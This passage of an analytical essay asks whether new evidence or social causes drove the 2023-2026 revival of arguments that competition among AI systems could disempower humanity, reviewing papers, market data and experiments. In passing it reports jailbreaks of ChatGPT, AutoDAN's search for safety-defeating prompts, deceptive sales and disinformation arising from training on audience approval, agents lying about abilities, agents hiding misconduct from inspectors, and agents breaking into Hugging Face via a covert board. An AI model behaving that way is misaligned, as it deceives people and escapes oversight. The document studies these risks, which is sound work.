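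The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that the physicists did learn something new, the logical fact that the theory implied the orbit. Ordinary Bayesian models can't represent this kind of learning, because they assume that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of every claim. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that proposals like Garber's can't solve the problem and that a conventional Bayesian solution works perfectly well. Both want to explain how a fact that everyone already knew can support a new theory, but they disagree about how to represent that support.

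Logical learning could matter a lot here, because selection arguments draw on facts that were familiar long before 2022, such as the tendency of firms to copy successful competitors. For example, a reader might think there is a 60% chance that selection can do no serious harm as long as every AI system obeys its owner. If this objection is sound, the reader's credence in the selection argument would be 8%, and if it fails, 38%, so overall credence is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 38% = 20%. The reader then studies Kulveit and colleagues' reply to the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If the reply convinces the reader that the objection fails, credence should rise to 38%, even though nobody has run an experiment. If the reader instead finds a flaw in the reply and concludes that the objection is sound, credence should fall to 8%.

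Good prose can also make someone more confident in a claim, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A person who has learned something from an argument should be able to name the step that changed their mind. The argument should hardly change the views of people who already knew that step, and its effect should last after competent critics have replied. The Marginal Revolution blogger whom Hendrycks failed to persuade apparently found no such step.

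The possibility of logical learning also weakens the timing test. A gap of decades between the facts and the change of view may have a social cause, but it may also mean that nobody had put the facts together properly. Bostrom had done much of this by 2004, so later papers contributed only the steps they added or clarified. A reader who had never come across Bostrom's essay could still learn the older steps from those papers, in which case logical learning and a growing audience would both have contributed to the change of view.

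### When social causes improve a field's judgement

Even if most people came to believe selection arguments because a funder paid for courses on them, it would be a mistake to conclude that the arguments are false. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by how people came to believe it instead of by the reasons for and against it.

How people came to hold an opinion affects how much weight others should give it. If a field would have come to believe a claim whether or not it was true, its belief is not evidence either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who had gone from 20% to 33% only because so many experts seemed persuaded, and then learned that the courses explained all of it, should return to 20%. Going below 20% would require a further reason. Ngo suggested that when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons for them keep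 changing, its members may be looking for arguments to support what they already want to believe. But Ngo considered this weak evidence and gave a counterexample, credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have given several quite different reasons to fear them, and the fear would still have been reasonable.

In 1976, the sociologist David Bloor set out what came to be known as the strong programme, which rules out explaining the views we share by evidence and the views we reject by fashion or ambition. *SOCI 325*, a course on the sociology of science, quotes his four requirements for the study of knowledge. It should look for the causes of beliefs, treat true and false beliefs impartially, explain both by the same types of cause, and apply the same treatment to itself. Anyone who attributes the growth of selection arguments to funding and recruitment should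 therefore ask whether funding and recruitment also kept the takeover scenario dominant before 2022.

Bloor accepted that other causes work alongside social ones, so the symmetry requirement doesn't by itself rule out evidence as a cause. Some later sociologists went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Barry Barnes, Steven Shapin and Harry Collins argued that social factors such as professional interests and political ideologies determined scientific judgement. If that were always true, asking whether evidence caused the revival would be pointless. The four tests require only that we ask the same questions of both sides and accept whatever mixture of causes we find.

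Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer the most useful account of what the social causes might be. They treat a new school of thought as something like a social movement, a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from colleagues. They propose that:

- such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field;
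- it is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as jobs, funding and prestige;
- it does better when its members have places to meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and academic departments;
- its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of the people it hopes to win over.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took an interest in this theory long before the revival. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the institute's website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He said new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and their champions also have to build networks and alliances. He gave the example of climate change, where scientists had good data and a theory to explain them, but the people who denied the problem organised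 first and succeeded in blocking policy.

That example also shows the limits of the theory as a test, because organisation helped people who were wrong and later helped people who were right. If the revival had high-status supporters, money, conferences and a message that suited its audience, this would help explain how it spread but would hardly affect the probability that selection arguments are true. The theory is also fairly loose. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) describes it as a set of generalisations about favourable conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks produced specific changes.

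Frickel and Gross describe how a field can change when people from outside its usual membership suddenly arrive. When women and African American scholars entered urban studies in the 1960s, they found that the accepted wisdom did not adequately reflect their own experience. The cause of the change was social, but the newcomers brought knowledge that the field had lacked. In *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, Rolin (2019) counts access to different bodies of evidence as a form of cognitive diversity, along with different skills and perspectives. A survey of urban studies in those years might have shown a large composition effect and few conversions, even as the field's picture of cities became more accurate.

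Scientists interpret data using background assumptions, which people who share them tend to overlook. The philosopher Helen Longino (1996) argues that criticism between scientists with different points of view limits the influence of personal preferences on those assumptions. She also rejects the idea that a practice must be either rational or social, since arguing with colleagues is both.

Ambition can also help a community find the truth. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has used mathematical models to argue that a community can reward people in ways that advance the truth even if they mostly want credit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such incentives depend on errors coming to light in reasonable time. Debunking Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between a common vaccine and autism took 12 years, even though other researchers could investigate that link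 directly. Nobody can yet check a forecast that humanity will slowly lose its influence over several decades, so researchers could win credit for a mistaken selection argument for a long time. For now, people have to find errors in these arguments mostly through criticism, where other fields can rely on failed predictions. It therefore matters a good deal whether the newcomers argued with the older members and got answers, or mainly talked to people who already agreed with them.

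## What evidence did the authors of the revival offer?

If new findings about AI persuaded the writers who revived selection arguments, their arguments should rely on those findings. Four texts did most to bring the arguments back: Hendrycks's paper of March 2023, a taxonomy of AI risks from June 2023, Kulveit and colleagues' paper of January 2025, and Müller and colleagues' paper of April 2026. The first three rely mostly on theory and history that were available before 2022. The fourth draws on more recent engineering.

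### Hendrycks's Darwinian argument

Hendrycks's teaching slides reduce the argument to three steps: natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will erode human control. In a footnote to the paper, Hendrycks says he wrote it "for a wide audience", unlike most of his work, which is for empirical researchers. So we should expect fewer experiments than usual, and their scarcity doesn't show that he knew of none.

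The support for the step about selfishness comes almost entirely from biology. Male lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. Animals also help one another, so Hendrycks goes through the explanations that biologists give for this and argues that they would not protect people from AI:

- Animals return favours when they expect to meet again, but humans would soon have little to offer a far more capable AI.
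- Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes, but AI systems share much more information with one another than with us.
- Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but a group made up only of AI systems would probably beat a mixed one.

The replies about returning favours and about mixed groups assume that AI systems will be much more capable than people. They concern a later period, so nothing chatbots did in 2022 or 2023 could have tested them directly. The reply about relatives depends on how little information AI systems have in common with us, whatever their abilities, and Hendrycks offers no recent finding for that either.

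Hendrycks uses the history of web browsers to show that selection works on things other than organisms. Microsoft made Internet Explorer impossible to remove and gave it other advantages, but users left as it failed on more and more websites. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so the winning design spread into a rival's product. The example supports the claim that selection operates on software, but it fits poorly with the claim that selection favours harmful traits, because Hendrycks describes users abandoning a slow, insecure browser for a better one.

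The history of AI is more relevant. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and could master other games too, but its makers could not tell from its code why it chose a move. Hendrycks argues that competition for performance drove the move to deep learning, and that the field lost transparency, separable parts and mathematical guarantees as a result.

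The switch to deep learning is the paper's best evidence that selection can outweigh a preference for safety, since researchers gave up properties they valued. But it is a single transition, and it was over well before the revival. Academic researchers with nothing to sell would probably have made the same switch, because deep learning solved problems that the older methods couldn't. We would learn more by studying whether developers who tried to keep their systems easy to inspect lost customers because of it, and whether regulation or customer demand ever offset the loss.

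The paper does include some recent observations. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got around its restrictions and obtained instructions for building a bomb and hotwiring a car. Cicero, which Meta trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, would cooperate with a human player and then betray them. Both cases show that AI systems can do things most people would not want, but not that systems with these faults spread faster than systems without them. Anyone who feared an AI takeover would also have expected similar behavior.

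### The argument is older than ChatGPT

Hendrycks was already working on something very similar in the summer of 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022), posted on 6 August, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, presented a course that he had spent eight months developing. The announcement listed a forthcoming lecture in the final part of the course, "Risks from Human-AI Coevolution", based on research that was also forthcoming.

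This was very probably an early form of the 2023 argument. The slides that share the paper's title belong to the same course, and the paper's conclusion uses the phrase "human-AI coevolution". The match is not certain, because the lecture was also going to cover mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system with its own goals. That idea belongs more to the takeover tradition.

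Two entries in the paper's reference list have access dates of 12 and 13 December 2022, which suggests that Hendrycks was gathering sources within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. Together with the August announcement, these dates make it much more likely that ChatGPT supplied an example for an argument already in progress, although someone startled by a new product could write a long paper quickly. Many readers first met the argument after using ChatGPT, so the product may have done more to persuade them than to persuade Hendrycks.

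### The production web

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways AI could harm a whole society. They ask whether an identifiable group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected harm, whether they intended it, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers yield six types of risk. Selection matters most in the type where nobody in particular is responsible. They illustrate this type with a story about a "production web".

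In the story, competing technology firms sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Some companies keep people at the centre of their operations, but they can't match the prices of their automated competitors. Eventually almost every company either automates fully or shuts down. Automated companies in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else.

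For years, goods become cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. But the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't safely stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity may die out.

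Critch and Russell identify two competitive pressures behind the loss of control. Automated companies work faster internally, and they close deals faster when the other company is also automated. In the production web, this second advantage grows as more trading partners automate, whereas the advantage of ordering without approval stayed constant in the earlier purchasing example. A company that could compete with human negotiators at first might therefore have to replace them later.

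The paper's evidence comes from finance, industry and biology. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch knew this field from having worked as an algorithmic stock trader. The oil and tobacco industries were built by people but have resisted people's attempts to regulate them. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up having to protect the trees.

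These cases make it easier to believe that automated systems can do harm without a culprit and that people might come to depend on something harmful. But the whole story also depends on fully automated companies outcompeting companies that keep people in charge. None of these cases shows that happening, and the paper cites no other evidence for it.

The story also predates the revival. Critch published several stories of this kind on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They describe concretely how interactions among many people and many AI systems might lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. An earlier post, from November 2020, had recommended research on such interactions but had not given a concrete account of how they might lead to extinction.

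Critch's readers found weaknesses in the 2021 version, in which each company's goal was roughly to maximise production in its sector. One commenter asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would have that goal. Readers also suspected that the story relied on ordinary misalignment inside individual AI systems, which would make it less of an alternative to the older worry than it seemed. In the 2023 version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This is easier to believe because real executives pursue these things. Criticism may well have improved the story, but the change didn't require any new observation.

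### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, which in shortened form are:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
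3. If they come to need people less, both of these influences will weaken.
4. Where such systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in others worse.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests, people could lose the ability to influence outcomes or even to keep themselves alive.

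The main statistics in the economic part of the argument support the second claim. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies that want their money have to provide those things, without anyone having to design the economy to serve people.

But the long stability of labour's share can also be used against the argument. It lasted through electrification, mass production and the computer, all of which replaced a great deal of human work. A prediction in 1925 that machines would soon cut workers out of the economy would have been wrong. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on 2018 work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI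 may come to outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. The reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about AI that figures from before AI became widespread cannot confirm.

The paper uses selection to explain why companies would replace people. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind competitors that give it up. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but have few such obligations for AI. Finally, people and firms may stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which would hasten the change they expect. This last pressure comes from foresight, as in Bostrom's example of a country that expects to be overtaken.

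The argument about governments similarly holds that a state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, because it would no longer depend on their work. States that live on oil revenue are a historical parallel, since their rulers can pay for armies and palaces without taxing ordinary wages. The parallel is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the new revenue arrives matter a good deal.

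The parts of the economic argument that concern AI itself rely on earlier warnings. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's writing from 2019 to support the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and Scott Alexander's from 2016 for the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves. Their contribution was to connect arguments about labour, culture and the state that others had mostly made separately.

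### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They say such systems may soon emerge from current trends in generative AI, which produces text and images; agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision; and embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines. This claim depends on current AI development, so they could hardly have made it in the same form in 2004.

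But much of the supporting theory is old. The authors draw on biological evolution and on decades of experiments with digital evolution, in which computer programs reproduce and mutate. The technology site Stuff notes that the "major transition" the authors warn about is a concept from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and the evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith.

They also argue that AI could evolve much faster than organisms do. An animal can't pass on what it learns through its genes, but an AI system could pass on acquired traits and improve its successors by design, according to HUN-REN. Bacteria can pick up useful genes from one another without waiting for the right mutation. The authors suggest that a large language model could do something similar by predicting what functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding and incorporating the code, Stuff reports.

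Recent engineering makes part of this more plausible. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, credit a 2023 publication with introducing language models as the source of mutations in an evolutionary program. PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt then applied evolution to prompts, the written instructions people give a model. AutoDAN, from 2024, uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts that defeat a model's safety restrictions. This work dates from after 2022 and bears directly on evolution, because it shows that developers can automate both variation and inheritance.

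In all of these tools, however, an engineer specifies what counts as success, as in Müller and colleagues' breeder scenarios. Müller and colleagues accept that evolvable AI would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if humans kept a breeder's control over it, and HUN-REN reports that they recommend "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. The tools show that AI can evolve when people want it to, but they are weak evidence that people will lose control over which systems reproduce, which is the greater danger.

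### Counting the references

Counting references gives a rough check on these judgements. The table below counts a reference as recent empirical work on AI if its listed date is 2022 or later and it reports what happened when researchers built or tested an AI system. Government documents, economic statistics, literature reviews and arguments about AI don't count, however recent they are. The table covers the three earlier texts, using the revised version of Hendrycks's paper. For *Gradual Disempowerment*, it covers the works cited from the introduction through the discussion of relative disempowerment, the scenario in which people stay comfortable but lose economic influence.

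| Text | Works counted | Dated 2022 or later | Recent empirical work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 87 | 5 | 4 |
| Critch and Russell | 64 | 13 | 0 |
| Kulveit and colleagues (introduction and economy, as described) | 24 | 12 | 0 |

All four studies in Hendrycks's list date from 2022. If the rule required a date after 2022, the last column would contain only zeros.

Hendrycks uses the four studies for different purposes. One, on generating images from text, illustrates the speed of progress. Another shows AI systems exploiting badly specified goals. The third is the Diplomacy study, and the fourth tests whether AI can forecast world events, an ability Hendrycks hopes might help political leaders avoid conflict. The argument from biology and competition would be nearly as strong without these studies. The passage on ChatGPT does not add to these four, because it cites a 2020 paper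 on GPT-3, an earlier model.

Critch and Russell cite 13 recent sources, nine of which are regulations, official frameworks, legislative hearings and testimony, or statements by political leaders. Most of the rest are public statements and essays by AI researchers. These sources show how quickly AI risk had become a political subject by mid-2023, but they aren't evidence that competition favours dangerous systems.

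Like the citation test, the count misses influences that authors never mention, and one important experiment could matter more than fifty minor ones. But a paper whose conclusion depended on a recent discovery would normally cite it. By the citation test, the three earlier texts don't support the view that new findings about AI produced the revival. The paper on evolvable AI supports it better, since recent engineering strengthens the paper's claim that AI could evolve. It appeared three years after Hendrycks's paper, though, so it can't explain how the revival began.

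### Tyler Cowen's demand for a model

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen found Hendrycks's paper unpersuasive and wanted a formal model. That request makes sense even for a paper written for general readers, because the argument depends on quantities that are easy to overlook in prose.

Consider Hendrycks's claim that an AI agent willing to break the law when it can get away with it will generally outperform one that never breaks it, because it has more options. Suppose that buyers, attracted by better results, would increase the number of rule-breaking agents by 20% a year relative to honest ones. Suppose also that inspectors catch and shut down a proportion *q* of the rule-breakers each year. The ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents is then multiplied each year by:

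**1.2 × (1 − q)**

Rule-breakers increase their share only if this is greater than 1, which requires *q* to be below one sixth, or about 17%. The ratio grows by 8% a year if inspectors catch 10% of rule-breakers, and shrinks by 10% a year if they catch 25%. These figures are invented, but any model of this kind has a threshold, and we can't tell from a purely verbal argument which side of it we are on.

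The model also supports Hendrycks's argument in one respect. He expects more capable AI agents to become better at hiding their misconduct, which would lower *q*. If detection fell from 25% to 10%, a harmful trait that had been dying out would start to spread, even though customers and regulators still wanted the same things. This possibility is more worrying than a simple claim that selfish agents always win, and researchers could investigate it by measuring detection rates.

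Writing an argument as an equation can also make mistakes easier to spot. Biologists use Hamilton's rule, *rb > c*, to describe when natural selection favours helping a relative. Here *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness, so the ratio of cost to benefit must be smaller than the relatedness. Hendrycks states the rule in words and reverses it, writing that the ratio must be greater. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the relatedness between an AI and a human would be close to zero, and so kin selection would hardly ever favour an AI that helped us at a cost to itself.

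A formal model would have shown readers which assumptions the conclusion needed, but it would not have given Cowen any new evidence about AI. Anyone who thought those assumptions unlikely could then have stated their reason for rejecting the conclusion.

### Can general theory be enough?

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues still described arguments that AI will evolve in harmful ways as "largely made in the abstract", citing Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues, among others. They accepted that such arguments show AI evolution to be possible in principle and identify conditions in which it could take hold. But they said the arguments lacked concrete detail about when and how selection would occur, which leaves readers unsure how serious or how near the threat is. Pilgrim and colleagues had some reason to emphasise this gap, since they were introducing an experiment meant to help fill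 it, but their description fits the papers well.

Hendrycks anticipated this sort of objection. He notes that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and that Darwin described evolution long before anyone knew what DNA did. Similarly, he argues, we can predict some traits of future AI agents from the competitive pressures on them, without knowing how engineers will build them. Demanding direct evidence of a process that lies mostly in the future would rule out any warning early enough to be useful. He also compares AI risk to pandemics, for which governments should prepare before they know one is coming.

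The comparison with pandemics supports taking precautions, which can be worthwhile against a danger that is only 5% likely, but it gives no reason to raise that estimate. The comparison with eclipses is more ambitious, but early astronomers had long records of past eclipses and could check each new prediction against the sky, while selection arguments about AI have no comparable record.

Climate science is a better precedent for relying on theory. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. Nobody had yet observed such warming. Modern estimates are closer to three degrees, so Arrhenius was right about the direction and not far off about the size. He could make this prediction because he combined general physics with measurements of how much heat the gas absorbs.

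The corresponding measurements for a selection argument would be how much faster AI systems spread when they have a harmful trait, and how much of that advantage developers, customers and regulators remove. None of the three earlier texts gives either figure. Hendrycks himself presents the risk as a question of degree. General theory and history were enough to support Bostrom's more modest conclusion in 2004, but Hendrycks concludes that selfish AI agents will probably prevail, which also requires estimates of those two quantities.

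## What have experiments and events since 2022 shown about selection among AI systems?

The experiments that come closest to measuring the advantage of a harmful trait date from December 2024 and later, too late to have influenced Hendrycks's paper or Critch and Russell's taxonomy. The earliest came only about a month before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The market for AI also changed over the same years, in ways that increased the scope for selection.

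### A market of close rivals

Customers can select among AI systems only if they have several to choose from. When Hendrycks posted his paper in March 2023, nobody could download a model close to the best ones. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2, released in mid-2023, was the first open-weight model to come close. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), then copy or modify the model without asking the developer.

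By October 2026, four companies had models of nearly equal strength. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a second Anthropic model. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5. When models are this close in ability, customers can choose by price, speed or manner and give up little quality.

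In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag behind proprietary models in days. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

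These lags don't shrink steadily, and the gap widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index, once put the average lag at three months, and its figure for the period since January 2026 is four months. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap is probably longer.

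For a selection argument, the exact gap matters less than what happens to a flaw once people can download the model. A company that finds a harmful trait in a model on its own servers can fix the model for every customer, but it can't fix copies that other people have downloaded. In the earlier purchasing-agent example, the regulator could not control such copies.

Adoption is also very uneven. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and a far more crowded open field, in which a few models have most of the users. So AI systems differ in how fast they spread, but we can't tell from adoption figures alone which traits are responsible. Low cost is a likely one, since a business can save a lot once an open model can do the task it needs. Flattery may be another. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that optimising models for human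 approval makes them sycophantic at the expense of accuracy.

### How one model inherits from another

Developers build new models from their own old ones and also learn from their competitors' models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model comes to resemble the stronger one, so distillation is a form of inheritance. The stronger model's owner doesn't have to agree, so a trait can pass between companies that have never shared code.

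Outsiders can't easily tell how much open-weight models owe to distillation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, which were starting to fall behind as a result. If that is right, developers have some control over who inherits from their models. But Raschka's figures don't yet show Chinese companies falling behind, because the leading Chinese model had the shortest lag of the five in the table.

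### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, bred strategies for a game about generosity. Twelve agents, all running the same language model, start with 10 units each. Each round, the experimenters pair them at random, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an individual does better by accepting gifts and making none. No two agents meet twice, so a giver can be repaid only by other agents that learn how it behaved. The experimenters therefore show each donor what its partner gave last time and a little of the history behind that decision.

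After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own strategy. The game then starts again, for ten generations in all. If every agent always gave away everything, average wealth within a generation would grow from 10 units to 30,720.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation took hold in three of the five runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, average wealth declined across the generations in all five, from an already very low level. Results with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash varied a good deal, and several promising runs ended in a crash. In their first generation, the three successful Claude populations gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, and the two unsuccessful ones gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population whose initial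 giving is below some threshold will inevitably end up mutually stingy, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

The same survival rule favoured different behaviour in different runs. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Whether generosity helped an agent survive depended on how the rest of the population treated agents that gave little. In another version of the experiment, donors could punish their partners by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. With this option, average wealth rose for Claude and fell sharply for Gemini, whose agents punished in about 14% of encounters, compared with less than 0.1% for Claude.

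Some of these changes may have nothing to do with selection. New agents rewrite the strategies they inherit, and a model that tends to write generous strategies would raise donations even if the experimenters picked survivors at random. In the Price equation, that part of the change is in the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this effect, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. They could not rule out the effect with this design.

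They also warned that cooperation isn't always good for people. Agents that represent rival companies could cooperate by fixing prices.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025) made the competition part of the training process. It came out nine months after *Gradual Disempowerment* and six months before the PNAS paper on evolvable AI.

The researchers had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions each time, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. Training reinforced the version that most of them preferred and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought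 of each version. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, using GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the percentages of messages in which it found each problem, before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
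| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, but most were rare to begin with. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which came from Qwen, where the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

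El and Zou's summary also makes the tradeoff between performance and honesty look clearer than it was, because it pairs results from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, it combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of about 56% against the untrained model, where 50% would be a tie. That advantage carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

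Win rates and misleading claims mostly rose together, but this doesn't establish that messages won because they misled. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though its win rate with text feedback rose by only half a percentage point. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Customers might have liked the invented material or the livelier writing around it. A more direct test would compare how often misleading and honest pitches win for the same product, which is close to measuring the covariance in the Price equation.

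The competitors here are drafts by a single model, and the selection happens during training, as in part 2 of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Markets could drive this selection, since a company has an obvious reason to train its model on whatever its customers choose. The resulting behaviour could then spread to other models. El and Zou cite 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes behavioural traits to another through hidden signals in the data it generates. In those experiments, the second model picked up the trait only if both had started from the same base model, so the effect may matter more within a family of models than between rival companies.

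### Pressure without selection

Competition can also change what agents do without changing which agents exist. In a March 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues, summarised by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and revised their own instructions as they went. They came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. This links dishonesty to success more directly than El and Zou's results do. But the change came from the agents' own revisions, not from successful agents being copied more often.

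In the same month, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reported on 16 agents in a small simulated world where they needed food to stay alive. They traded with one another 11 or 12 times when they needed little food, 29 times at a middle level of need and 8 times at the highest. Most settings had only one run, so the exact pattern may not hold up. Each game started afresh, with no strategies carried over, so the agents were responding to scarcity and had not evolved under it.

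The PNAS paper followed in April. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread from agent to agent but says the strength of this effect is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that saw what the others were doing may have been the ones most inclined to join in anyway.

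### Two markets for arithmetic

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment that met all the Lewontin conditions and included a comparison group without selection. Each run had 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer at all.

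Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, giving it a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A language model rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary the text but no information about what made agents profitable.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran three versions of this, ten times each:

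- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, because 100 − (500 × 20%) = 0.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that they wrote. They broke even at 100 tokens.
- In the neutral version, nobody earned or paid anything. Each round the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also picked at random.

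| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection was severe at first. The average agent, with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market. At either rate, it would go bankrupt in five rounds.

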